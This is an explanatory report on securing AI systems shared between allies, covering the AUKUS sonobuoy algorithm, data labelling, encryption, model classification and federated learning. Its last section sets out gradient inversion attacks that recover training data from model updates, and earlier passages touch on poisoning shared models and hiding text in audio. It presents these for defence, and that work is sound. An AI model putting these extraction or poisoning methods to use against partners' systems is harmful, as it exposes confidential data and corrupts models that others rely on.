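# Security safeguards for AI systems shared between allied governments

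## What allied governments share and how sharing exposes them

Security safeguards for shared AI systems are the technical measures, rules and agreements that allied governments use to limit the harm that a flaw, intrusion or change of policy in one country can do to the others. In a joint programme, two or more governments build, exchange or operate a system together. Such a programme needs knowledge from two older subjects, the handling of secrets between allies and the study of how to attack and defend software that learns from data, because every copy of an AI model carries traces of the data used to train it. In this report, a partner is a government in a joint programme, together with its agencies and armed forces.

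### Some terms from AI and computer security

Most of the systems in question are machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from examples and not from rules that a programmer wrote out. Training means showing the model examples and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs come closer to the right answers. In the usual method each adjustment has the form

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

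where the gradient measures how much the model's error would grow if each weight rose slightly. Once training ends, the weights determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and ordinary software to run them has the model, and the weights of a modest sound classifier fit on a memory stick.

Security engineers mostly care about three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something. Integrity means nobody has altered data, a model or a system without authority. Availability means authorised users can access what they need when they need it. These properties can conflict. For example, keeping a spare copy in every capital improves availability but weakens confidentiality.

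Two tools for checking a file's integrity recur throughout this subject: cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 method, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. A digital signature ties a file to its sender, who makes it with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature matters because an attacker who can replace a file can often also replace the hash published beside it. Cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand cover both tools in *AI Data Security* (2025), from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to the summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, the agencies want data hashed in storage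 and in transit, and each trusted revision signed in a way that a future quantum computer could not forge. Neither tool can establish that the file was good when the sender signed it, so a recording with the wrong label would still pass both checks.

### What can change hands

"Sharing AI" covers at least six different transactions, and they expose different people.

| What a partner shares | What the recipient gains | Who is exposed |
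|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as sound recordings | Material to train any model for any purpose, and to study again years later with better tools | The giver, because recordings carry information about the sensor as well as the target |
| Labelled data | The same, plus the analysts' judgement of what each recording contains | The giver, because labels show what its analysts can recognise and what they miss |
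| Model updates | A better shared model without the recordings | The giver somewhat, since updates carry traces of the data; the recipient too, if an update is corrupt |
| Finished weights | A model to run, copy, retrain or take apart offline | The giver, who loses control of the copies; the recipient, who runs something it cannot fully inspect |
| Access to a hosted model | Answers to its questions, for as long as the host allows | Mostly the recipient, since the host can see the questions and stop answering them |
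| An agent | Tasks done on its own network | Mostly the recipient, whose files and tools the agent can reach |

Sharing raw data gives a partner the most and is the hardest to undo. In August 2026, Ukraine gave British researchers access to a database of battlefield observations from thousands of cameras and sensors, Army Technology reported. A partner can promise to delete shared data or model weights later, but the government that shared them has no good way to confirm that every copy is gone. Federated learning is a compromise in which each partner keeps its data and sends only changes to the model.

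An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions to carry out tasks. Sharing one can expose the recipient's systems, because the recipient has to give it logins, whereas the usual worry with a shared dataset is whether the recipient will store it safely. In May 2026 CISA (2026) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on adopting agents. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the first cyber security guidance specifically on agents from these five countries, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

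A government can also keep the data and the model to itself and share only a conclusion. Nicolas Groffman, a defence company's general counsel, gives a hypothetical example in *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will*, a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. An ally tells a coast guard that a vessel near a subsea cable is suspicious, but doesn't share the acoustic signature or satellite track behind the warning. This is safe for the ally, but the coast guard has no evidence to check.

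### The AUKUS sonobuoy algorithm

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, is a real example. Pillar I is a plan to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other military technology, including AI, and one of its early products was software for finding submarines.

The United States, Australia and Britain all fly the Boeing P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that drops sonobuoys, floating sensors that pick up underwater sound and relay it to the crew. In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for AUKUS day to day, said in Washington that teams were writing an algorithm to let each country's P-8s use data from the others' buoys, C4ISRNET reported. Breaking Defense's *P-8 ‘trilateral algorithm’ to hit field this year* (2024) lists 120 of the aircraft in American service, 12 in Australian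 and nine in British, so the two smaller fleets stood to gain data from a much larger area of sea.

Breaking Defense noted that sonobuoy data is highly sensitive even among the Five Eyes because it reveals what a country can detect, where it has put its buoys and what it is tracking. Groffman similarly writes that a shared sensor can reveal its location, range, sensitivity and acoustic library, the collection of known sounds that analysts compare new ones against.

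The software reached the three fleets at quite different speeds. In December 2023 the defence ministers announced that their countries had demonstrated common algorithms for one another's sonobuoy data and would deploy them on the P-8A and other systems (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement*, 2023). Two weeks later the UK government disclosed that British-supplied algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time (*Dstl AI success with AUKUS*, 2023). Breaking Defense expected the partners to field the shared algorithm by the end of 2024, which was too early, at least outside the United States.

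In March 2025 the partners tested new versions against each other in a US Navy exercise called Black Widow. That July, an Australian P-8A carried the AI for the first time, at Exercise Talisman Sabre. The AI analysed data during the flight and passed its findings to the operators. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), Wing Commander Kate Conroy said, "AI is a helper, not a decider." The department says the algorithms locate submarines faster than human operators could alone, but it has published no error rates to go with the claim.

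British algorithms flew on American aircraft in 2023, but in June 2026 they were still not in use on Britain's own P-8 Poseidons. Asked whether the Royal Air Force had deployed AI on the aircraft, the defence minister Luke Pollard replied that the algorithms "are planned to be flown" on them in future, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Boeing P-8* (2026). The Royal Australian Air Force also says the algorithms are not yet on British Poseidons. Pollard said Britain was meanwhile receiving data and operational lessons from its partners' use of the software, which left it relying on what those partners chose to share.

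In other AUKUS trials, the partners have shared AI models and control of autonomous systems as well as data. In a 2024 exercise, drones from all three nations flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained AI models and loaded them onto the aircraft, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. That October, operators in the United States remotely controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence. The partners have since begun building an "AI Toolbox" for rapidly training, retraining and sharing models, and have tested early versions at a British army experiment, the Ministry of Defence told the UK Parliament in the written answer *AUKUS* (2026). *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*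 (Singsit, 2026) reported another trial in October 2026. Of these developments, the toolbox is probably the most consequential for security, because it could also quickly put bad models onto three countries' equipment.

Britain and the United States want to go further as a pair. On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced "the launch of work" on an AI and autonomy partnership, though not a signed agreement, in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). The partnership pairs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office with Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. Its stated aims include trusted, interoperable systems and the protection of sea lanes and air space. The British taskforce, which dates from June 2026, is exempt from some standard financial and procedural controls so that it can move quickly. The UK government's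 *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* also commits it to strict policies and assurance processes. It is not yet settled how the taskforce will reconcile speed with assurance when the software comes from another country.

### Four threats

An outside attacker needs only one way in, and will look for the least protected partner. Suppose three partners each hold a full copy of the weights, and the chance of a theft in a given year is 2% for two of them and 10% for the third. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

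1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 13.6%.

Perfect security at one of the two stronger partners would lower that risk only to 11.8%, while raising the weakest partner to the others' level would lower it to 5.9%. The numbers are invented, and real intrusions are not independent, since a foothold in one network often helps with the next, but the calculation shows why allies take such an interest in each other's defences. In their 2023 statement, the AUKUS ministers promised comparable security standards for transfers of sensitive technology and described joint work on the cyber security of naval suppliers. Besides theft, allies face the risk of poisoning, in which an intruder who can alter the weakest partner's recordings before training may be able to spoil the model that everyone uses.

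Insiders can compromise a shared system using access they already have. A careless analyst might copy recordings to an unapproved laptop, or an engineer under pressure from a foreign intelligence service might change a few hundred labels. Encrypting the link between two countries prevents neither, because both people are authorised to use it. A joint programme increases the risk because each government depends on another government's vetting of people it will never meet.

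A partner can also learn more than it agreed to learn without breaking any rules. If country A sends recordings so that country B can train a classifier, B's engineers can also work out the faintest sound that A's equipment picks up, just by examining them. Cryptographers call such a participant "honest but curious", meaning that it follows every step of the procedure correctly and studies whatever it receives. That seems a fair default assumption about allies with professional intelligence services.

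A partner or supplier can also cut off service because of a policy dispute, a new export rule, or a company's decision to stop selling to armed forces. Users lose a hosted model as soon as the host cancels their access, whereas weights on a partner's own computers keep running but slowly go out of date. Horowitz acknowledged in 2024 that AUKUS had yet to settle what happens when one nation leaves a Pillar II project, or who owns the data and development rights. Two years later, Pollard described the scope of the AUKUS agreement on autonomy and AI in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), which lists joint development, resilience and interoperability but not ownership or withdrawal.

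If allied governments trust each other fully and drop the checks between them, anyone who breaks into one country's systems also gains the access that the others gave it. A partner's good intentions don't help once an intruder is using its passwords. Allies' interests also differ somewhat, since each government has its own courts, elections and relationships with other countries.

Treating partners as hostile defeats the programme's purpose because it gives up the data they contribute. Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said in an Australian Department of Defence article (2024) that the coalition was stronger because its systems no longer trained solely on American operational data. The remaining option is to base trust on the item being shared and its purpose. Groffman suggests something similar for AUKUS's wider circle of friends, with deeper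 access for states that meet higher cyber security and export-control standards. Such checks also help an honest partner, which can use signed records to show that a corrupt file came from somewhere else.

### Countries A, B and C

Public accounts of AUKUS omit most of the details that matter here, such as who holds which weights, so this section uses an invented programme as an example. Three allied countries, A, B and C, are building a classifier of underwater sounds. It takes thirty seconds of sound from a sonobuoy and returns a probability for each possible source: merchant ship, fishing vessel, whale, and several types of submarine.

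Country A has the most aircraft and the largest archive, mostly from the deep ocean, and offers to host the computers for the joint work. It wants to hide where it laid its buoys and how faint a sound they can detect.

Country B's archive is smaller, but its analysts have spent thirty years labelling it, often down to the individual vessel. B guards these labels most closely because anyone who sees which submarines B can tell apart can also infer which ones it cannot.

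Country C has few aircraft and the smallest security budget. It contributes recordings from shallow, busy straits, where echoes off the seabed change sounds and a model trained only on A's archive would do badly. C does not want the others to reconstruct its patrols from the dates and positions of its recordings. It also worries about relying on A's computers, because it would need the tool most in a crisis, which A might prefer to stay out of.

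If the classifier works, the three plan to add an agent that reads its output, searches each navy's records for earlier detections and drafts a report for the operator. First, they have to agree on where the recordings will go. A wants them all in its own data centre, which would probably produce the best model. B would rather keep its recordings and send only model updates. C will accept either if it gets its own copy of the weights at the end, but A and B have seen C's security budget and doubt that C could protect the weights.

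## Controlling who may use shared data

Suppose A agrees to let an analyst in B study one of its sonobuoy recordings. Both governments want only that analyst to be able to open the file, but it will cross networks that neither fully controls. A's network defences cannot protect the file once it has left the network, so militaries increasingly attach the access rules to the file itself, an approach they call data-centric security.

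### One recording on its way from A to B

A starts by attaching a confidentiality label, machine-readable information that states the file's classification and permitted recipients. (The training labels that B's analysts write, which name the vessel in a recording, are a different thing.) NATO sets the format in STANAG 4774, one of its standardization agreements. According to Army Technology, in an article promoting the British software company Isode, such a label can carry a classification level, limits on which nations or organisations may receive the file, and dates for review or expiry. A's label might contain:

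Policy: country A; classification: SECRET; releasable to: A, B; review: March 2031

Software cannot check whether A chose the right values. If an officer enters "A, B, C" by mistake, every later check will work correctly and C will get the recording. Officers probably err more often by releasing too little, since releasing too much can end a career and they rarely hear about the opposite mistake. Overly strict labels tend to last because of originator control, the rule that the country which supplied information decides who else may receive it. Even if B thinks a label is absurdly strict, only A can change it.

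A then binds the label to the recording. Otherwise someone could take the label from a harmless weather file and put it on the sonobuoy data. STANAG 4778 covers this step, using digital signatures and related methods to reveal any change to the file or its label. A simple version is

signature = sign with A's private key (hash of recording, hash of label)

Any later change to the recording or the label breaks the signature, though a thief who obtained A's private key could still relabel anything.

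When B's analyst asks to open the file, somebody has to establish who the analyst is. A does not want to keep accounts for thousands of foreign staff, and it would not hear when one of them changed jobs or lost a clearance. Under federated identity, B checks its own analyst's login and sends A's system a signed statement of the analyst's nationality, clearance and unit. The system then applies a rule such as

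allow if clearance ≥ classification, and nationality is on the label, and the unit needs the file for its work

American intelligence agencies have standardised the need-to-know condition. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Need-To-Know Access Control Encoding Specification* defines how systems combine tags on the data with attributes of the user.

The "≥" comparison is hard to apply between countries because they do not share one scale. Suppose A has three levels of secrecy and B has four. Matching A's middle level to B's second would admit people with light vetting, while matching it to B's third would exclude analysts whom A would accept. Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) that the alliance has to work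 across 32 national classification systems. In *Zero Trust Data Format (ZTDF)*, the American software company Virtru describes a format that automatically converts an American "Top Secret" marking to its British equivalent when a British user opens the file. Officials must first negotiate which markings are equivalent, however, and some national categories have no counterpart abroad.

Because passwords can be stolen, a design called zero trust checks every request for access, wherever on the network it comes from. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) summarizes the approach as "never trust, always verify" and "assume breach", and applies it to devices and applications as well as people. B's analyst would need an approved laptop as well as a password, and the system would check again before opening the next file. If an account that usually opens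 ten recordings a day suddenly requests four thousand, the system can block it. A thief who used the analyst's own unlocked laptop to take ten a day would be much harder to detect. When an AI agent makes a request for a user, the system must also decide whose permissions apply.

The file also has to pass a cross-domain gateway, a controlled connection that inspects and filters traffic between networks of different security levels or countries. Army Technology describes an Isode product that lets data through in one direction only, restricts messages to permitted structures, and can compare each label with an exact list of allowed ones. These checks suit short, structured messages better than sound recordings. A thirty-second recording with 8,000 samples a second contains 240,000 samples, and an insider who replaced the lowest bit of each could hide 30,000 characters of text with no audible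 change. The gateway could scramble those bits in every file, which would destroy the hidden text but add a little noise. That noise is unwelcome when the most valuable recordings are of very faint sounds.

Finally, the system logs who requested which file, on what device and with what result. If A later finds its recording somewhere it should not be, investigators can start with the people listed in the log. The log cannot record what the analyst did after opening the file. A person can photograph a screen, and an engineer can convert a thousand recordings into a table of numbers for training, usually without the recordings' labels.

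### What encryption adds

A label protects a file only if the software handling the file enforces it. Anyone can open A's recording on a server that doesn't enforce labels. The Five Eyes countries have tried to fix this with ACP 240, an Allied Communication Publication developed under the Combined Communications-Electronics Board, where the five countries agree on common military communications. Virtru (2025), which sells software for the standard, reported in October that Five Eyes partners had adopted it and that NATO and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were adopting it.

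At the centre of ACP 240 is the Zero Trust Data Format, or ZTDF, which encrypts the file and makes the key depend on the rules. The documentation from Stormshield, a French security company, sets out the procedure:

1. Software on A's side generates a fresh key and encrypts the recording with it.
2. It encrypts that key with the public key of a key access server, a computer that releases keys.
3. It stores the encrypted key and the access rules in a manifest, a small file that travels with the recording.
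4. When B's analyst wants to open the recording, the analyst's software sends a request to the server.
5. The server checks the rules and, if the analyst meets them, unlocks the key.

Anyone can copy the file, but nobody can use the copy unless the server grants access. OpenTDF (2021), the open specification on which ZTDF builds, lets the owner manage access after the file has left the organisation. It also ties the access rules to the key so that nobody can loosen them undetected. For NATO use, ZTDF requires certain signed statements that are optional in the general format.

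A can encrypt a recording offline, but B's analyst needs a connection to the key server to decrypt it, which is difficult for a patrol aircraft over the ocean. B's crew could open the files before take-off, but the aircraft would then carry readable copies. OpenTDF also allows different organisations to host key servers. If B's own server can release the whole key, the crew no longer depends on A, but A depends on B to enforce A's rules. If each country's server holds half the key, either country can stop the other from opening the file. The partners have to decide who should be able to block access in a crisis, which will matter particularly to C.

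Encryption also prevents the gateway from examining the sound in a file, though it can still read the manifest. The partners can either give the gateway its own access to keys, which makes it an attractive target for intruders, or let files through without inspecting the sound. Virtru says Everfox, a gateway maker, is integrating Virtru's software into its products so that they can transfer ACP 240 files. Virtru calls adopting such a standard a milestone, but describes implementing it across many different systems as "the hard part". ZTDF also does not protect the recording once the analyst has legitimately opened the file, because the software then holds an ordinary, unencrypted copy.

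### How far NATO and AUKUS have got

In February 2025, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, approved a Data Strategy for the Alliance based on the same ideas. It commits NATO to protecting shared data "at source", with control based on confidentiality and "originator-defined rules". The strategy also calls for a balance between the "responsibility to share" and need-to-know, the principle that people should see only the information their work requires. It does not specify what happens when the two conflict, for instance when a NATO commander needs a file and the country that supplied it refuses access. Because the strategy is not a treaty, that decision remains with the country.

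Allies plan to share data mainly through the Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, a set of linked national and NATO data stores with common rules and identity checks. It also covers AI models. In an earlier implementation plan, NATO aimed for a first working version by the second quarter of 2025, including a cloud platform and groups of allies, companies and universities that commit to sharing and labelling data together. As of October 2025, pilot projects for sharing classified data were still only planned for the end of the year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Digital Transformation* (2025), which expected full development by 2028. The delay is only partly technical. CEPA, a Washington think tank that interviewed NATO officials and companies, found governments resisting the ecosystem, and one expert described reluctance to share "beyond what is immediately relevant".

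AUKUS is a smaller and closer group, and in 2025 it tested data sharing at CWIX, NATO's annual exercise in Poland for checking whether allied systems work together. The Royal Navy, which led the AUKUS trials, reports that the partners fed information from various uncrewed systems into computer systems and showed that the other nations could use data entered into one country's programme. Britain hired Nexor, a company in Nottingham, to continue developing the systems for all three countries. The trials tested whether the right data would arrive. The Royal Navy reported no results on whether the systems kept data from the wrong users, such as how often they refused unauthorised users or how they handled wrongly labelled files.

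Sharing data at all is still difficult. CEPA found that the three AUKUS countries have no common standard for accrediting, or formally approving, the systems that handle data. As a result, it wrote, they cannot exchange data at even the lowest security level, and their staff cannot turn on cameras in joint online meetings or edit the same document. That can't be true of every network, since British algorithms were processing data on American patrol aircraft in 2023, but it may well be true of the ordinary office systems people use to plan joint projects.

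### What label should a model carry?

A confidentiality label is a digital version of the stamp on a paper document, and it works better for documents than for a model trained on ten thousand files. Once AI has processed shared data, Lynch said in Breaking Defense, "we're no longer simply asking who can share what". The alliance also has to ask whose model produced a result and what data it was trained on. Lynch wants common documentation for models so that commanders can find this out. Defense News' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reported the same speech as a call for one common AI model. That would be far harder to agree on, because a single set of weights would be subject to every ally's restrictions.

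The invented programme runs into this problem early. Suppose the three countries accept A's proposal and pool 10,000 recordings in A's data centre.

| Recordings | Number | May go to |
|---|---|---|
| A's older deep-ocean archive | 6,000 | A, B, C |
| A's recent recordings of quiet submarines | 2,000 | A, B |
| B's recordings, with its analysts' training labels | 1,500 | A, B, C |
| C's recordings from the straits | 500 | A, B, C |

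The cautious rule is to give the model the highest classification found among its training files and to release it only to countries that may receive every file. In symbols,

recipients of model = recipients of file 1 ∩ recipients of file 2 ∩ … ∩ recipients of file 10,000

where ∩ means "those on both lists". Here the result is A and B. C may not have the model, even though it supplied 500 recordings and 80% of the files carry no restriction against it. One restricted file would have had the same effect as 2,000. With more owners the rule can exclude everybody. If one file may go only to A and B, another only to A and C, and another only to B and C, no country is on all the lists, and strictly speaking nobody may even train the model.

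The rule makes sense if the contents of the files can be recovered from the weights, which is sometimes possible because models can memorise parts of their training data. But one recording among ten thousand may have almost no influence on the model, and under the rule the model is still restricted as if it contained a perfect copy. The rule can also be too lax. A might be willing to release each of its 6,000 older recordings, yet a model trained on all of them could reveal, through the submarines it fails to recognise, which ones A has never recorded. Someone therefore still has to examine the finished model and classify it separately from its training data.

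The partners also need a rule for the model's answers. If the answers carry the model's label, A could not warn C about a submarine in C's own straits. If they carry no label, C could learn a good deal about the model by having a willing colleague in B ask it enough questions. A sensible compromise would let A and B release single detections but not large batches of scores.

One way to give C a model is to train two classifiers. All three countries receive a common one built from the 8,000 unrestricted recordings, while A and B keep another that also draws on the 2,000 restricted ones. Engineers can train the common model first, copy it, and continue training the copy on the restricted recordings. If they instead start with the full model and adjust it for C, C's version will retain traces of the restricted files. Having two models also doubles the testing, and their results will sometimes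 conflict. Lynch gave a nearly identical example, in which two allies' national models produce contradictory reports and a NATO commander has to decide which to believe.

The partners could instead leave the restricted files out and train a single model for everyone. This is simpler, and all three navies would get the same answer to the same sound. But a country restricts the files it values most, so the loss may be far out of proportion to the number of files. Suppose the pool contains 200 recordings of one very quiet submarine type and 180 of them are in the restricted set. Leaving that set out removes 20% of all the files but 90% of the recordings of that submarine. The partners also need to decide before training starts, because the only sure way to remove a file's influence later is to train again without it.

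A can also grant a waiver that keeps the recordings from C but allows C to have a model trained on them. This fits originator control because A makes the decision. A good waiver would name one version of the model, specify whether C gets the weights or only access to a hosted copy, and forbid C to pass it on. Before signing, A would want evidence of how much the weights reveal about the recordings. Engineers can test the model by trying to extract recordings from it, or train it with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one record.

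Waivers are harder to obtain when the data has many owners. If the restricted recordings came from twelve agencies and each had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all twelve would agree is 0.95¹² ≈ 54%. Some of A's recordings may also have come from a fourth country outside the programme, and A cannot waive another government's rule. Above all, a waiver for weights is permanent in practice. A can set its key server to stop opening a recording for B at any time, but it cannot revoke access to weights that C has already decrypted and loaded.

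For this programme, the best arrangement is probably the common model for everyone, a further-trained version for A and B, and a waiver for the few restricted recordings that would help C most, such as those of submarines known to use its straits. It would be easier still if an officer added a second marking to each file when it is recorded, stating who may receive models trained on it. This would take a few seconds, while working it out for 2,000 old files after people have moved on could take months.

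### The dispute over sharing

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, said in November 2026 that outdated security policies hold back NATO's use of AI by limiting what classified information allies can share, according to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026). Sputnik attributed the remarks to the publication Rapporteur, but it is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in NATO's failings, so its summary deserves some caution. Lynch had made much the same complaint to an American audience in May, saying that commercial data enters NATO's intelligence systems mostly through "exceptions and workarounds" and that the alliance needs new classification guides and release rules.

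The drawbacks are easy to see in military exercises. In Estonia in May 2026, British and French soldiers carried phones that showed their own country's positions but not each other's, and neither could see the Estonian radar data, according to the Associated Press report *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (ABC News, 2026). On another exercise, American soldiers photographed their digital maps with a mobile phone and sent the pictures to a group chat. Italian troops had the same phones and software as the Americans, but the two forces could not exchange data. The group chat is a strong argument for Vandier's side even on security grounds, because when the approved route is too slow, people use one that has no labels, gateway or log.

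AI increases what allies lose by withholding data. Ukraine declassified its information on Russian positions so that it could share the data widely through DELTA, its digital battlefield map. An American officer who had observed the system told the AP that when Russian missiles began getting through in unusual numbers, engineers used DELTA's records to discover within an hour that the missiles were diving from a different altitude. A single radar crew would probably have missed the pattern. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) argues more broadly that the alliance's collective security now depends on data.

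Need-to-know rules reduce the risk of a leak by limiting how many people have access. Suppose each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a file in a given year, through carelessness or otherwise. With 200 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 2,000 it is about 86%. These figures are only illustrative, but no gateway removes the link between the number of people with access and the risk. CEPA, which favours much more sharing, accepts that one ally with weak cyber security becomes "a liability for all". Strict rules can also be a condition of sharing, because an ally that is unsure how others will protect its secrets may stop contributing them, or stop collecting them in places where exposure would endanger a source.

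Engineers at a US Army laboratory in Germany have built the Data Backbone, which carries sensor data from NATO's borders to headquarters across Europe. All NATO nations have agreed to back it. A large limitation is that its designers built it for unclassified data, and deciding what to declassify can take weeks, an American colonel said in Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO’s data-sharing system faces political hurdle*. Britain is helping to develop the system, but its defence ministry said it "will not declassify sensitive military information simply to share it through the network". Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, who commands Estonia's forces, said that the technology works but "we always crash into the issue of national rules".

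Declassification is a crude way to share data because it removes the data's protection. Britain's statement rules out declassifying secrets, but not sharing them with cleared allies. Labels and encryption are meant for that kind of sharing, and NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Data Pillar* (2024) presents fine-grained control as the way to share safely with partners. Better tools would only shift part of the delay to labelling, however, because an official must still decide what goes on each label. Allies could shorten that step by agreeing in advance on default labels for whole classes of data, so that officials consider only the exceptions.

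It seems reasonable to base those defaults on how long the information stays sensitive. A drone's position is very valuable for ten minutes but has little value the next day, so Vandier's argument is strongest for that kind of data. A submarine may sound much the same for decades. If A's recordings leak, an adversary could learn what A can hear and spend years making its boats quieter, so the delays and restrictions of need-to-know are easier to defend for such data. However, need-to-know is hard to apply to training. An analyst can explain why a case requires ten recordings, but a training run needs all of them, and nobody can say beforehand which ones will matter. Need-to-know can still apply to people. A can give the training software access to the whole archive while preventing all engineers, including its own, from browsing it.

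## Training one model on several countries' data

In the invented programme, B would rather keep its recordings at home and use federated learning, which avoids many of the release decisions that a shared archive requires. The finished model still needs a label, and the partners have to consider how much an update reveals about the recordings used to produce it and what happens if one partner sends a bad update.

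### One round, step by step

A coordinating computer, the aggregator, sends every partner the same starting model. Each partner trains it on its own recordings and returns the changed weights, or just the changes. The aggregator averages what it receives into a new model and sends that out, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving. The usual average counts each partner in proportion to its data:

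w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights that partner k returns, n_k for the number of recordings it trained on, and n for the total.

Suppose A uses only the 6,000 recordings that it will release to everyone, while B uses 1,500 and C uses 500. Their shares are 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. If one particular weight ends up at 0.40 in A's copy, 0.48 in B's and 0.80 in C's, its new value is

(0.75 × 0.40) + (0.1875 × 0.48) + (0.0625 × 0.80) = 0.44

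The aggregator repeats this for every weight in the model. Training on C's shallow-water recordings had raised this weight to 0.80, and averaging reversed most of that increase. C joined the programme to get a model that works in its straits, so it might reasonably ask for a larger share of the average than one based on its 500 recordings.

*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) proposed federated learning between allies before AUKUS existed. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded the work. The paper compares coalitions that share data with coalitions that share models, and finds sharing models useful when the data is too large to move or would reveal details of the equipment that collected it. A has the same concern about revealing details of its sonobuoys.

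Most of the difficulties Verma and colleagues list arise because the partners' data does not match. One country may use different names for the same thing, or have no examples of a class that the others know well. B's analysts label individual vessels, for instance, while A's may write only "fishing vessel". The researchers propose that the aggregator send out conversion rules before training starts, and that partners exchange a few samples where their classes are badly uneven. Exchanging even a few samples would require the release decisions that B hoped to avoid. The researchers also suggest keeping several models and choosing between them by type of input, which might suit a programme that covers both deep ocean and shallow straits.

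They also give a rule for when a partner gains from pooling. If Q is the number of distinct training examples and ν is the fraction that are wrong, the partner gains as long as Q(1 − ν) rises. Suppose 2% of B's 1,500 labels are wrong, which leaves 1,470 good ones, and 10% of A's 6,000 are wrong. Pooling gives B 6,870 good examples, so B should accept A's labels despite their higher error rate. The rule assumes that errors are few and accidental. Someone who chooses the errors deliberately can do far more damage with the same number.

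*Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), a RAND commentary by Vanessa Geidel, an analyst in its Australian office, argues for this method. Geidel wants Australia to train shared models with countries such as Japan, Singapore and South Korea to detect cyber attacks and disinformation and to monitor shipping. Countries that restrict sending raw data abroad could still take part, and they would depend less on large technology companies. One of her examples, a fraud detector from the Taiwanese company Fubon Financial Holdings, had an 80% success rate and kept NT$360 million from criminals. That result is encouraging, but banks fighting fraud have less reason than intelligence services to study one another's model updates.

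The commentary's political argument depends on a technical premise that it overstates. It describes federated learning as anonymising data and working "without compromising data sovereignty", but does not discuss attacks on the updates. The recordings stay in their home country, but the updates sent abroad can still reveal information about them.

### Reading recordings out of an update

The simplest attack uses only division to recover a recording from an update. Each artificial neuron in a network's first layer multiplies the input by its weights and adds a number called a bias, and in many networks a neuron stays inactive for most inputs. If only one recording in a batch activates a given neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights equals the recording multiplied by some number c, and the gradient for its bias equals c. Suppose the recording begins 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and c is 3. The update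 then contains 0.6, 1.5, −0.3 for the weights and 3 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the recording exactly.

In larger batches, several recordings usually activate the same neuron, so their contributions to the update mix. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) presents a way to separate many of them. The program recovers the examples that share a neuron with no others, subtracts their contributions from the update, and looks for more examples that this has isolated.

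The attack was tested on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer, random starting weights and a single training step. An aggregator that followed the rules and only examined the update recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It recovered 94.7% in batches of 128 but only 17.5% in batches of 256. With handwritten digits, it recovered only 48% from batches of 64. An aggregator that tampered with the starting model before sending it out could recover more than 90% of several kinds of data in batches of several hundred.

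The unusual pictures were recovered first, because they activate neurons that ordinary ones don't. This is a problem for a navy, because if C has recorded a new type of submarine only once, that recording may be the easiest for an attacker to recover.

The method needs a first layer in which every neuron receives the whole input. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave two common cases to future work. One is a convolutional first layer, which scans small patches of the input and is often used in models for images and sound. The other is federated averaging, in which each partner takes many training steps before sending back its results.

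A more general attack works by trial and error. The attacker starts with random noise, calculates the update it would have produced, and adjusts the noise until the calculated update matches the real one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried this on modern image models and mostly failed, even though they made it easy for the attacker by using one picture per batch, one training step and known labels. They recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern classifiers, and adding a second picture to the batch prevented that. The attack also failed on all three models that locate objects in photographs under normal training.

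Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. Each result rests on a single target picture, and Valadi and colleagues excluded attackers who use a pretrained image generator to fill in the gaps. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) credits such generators with much of the recent progress in these attacks, and describes other attacks that combine information from several rounds or recover text. Valadi and colleagues do report counter-examples to their findings. An attack that failed on one older network succeeded once a normalisation step was moved from after a convolution to before it. They also warn that the small, low-resolution models common in medical imaging resemble the ones they could break.

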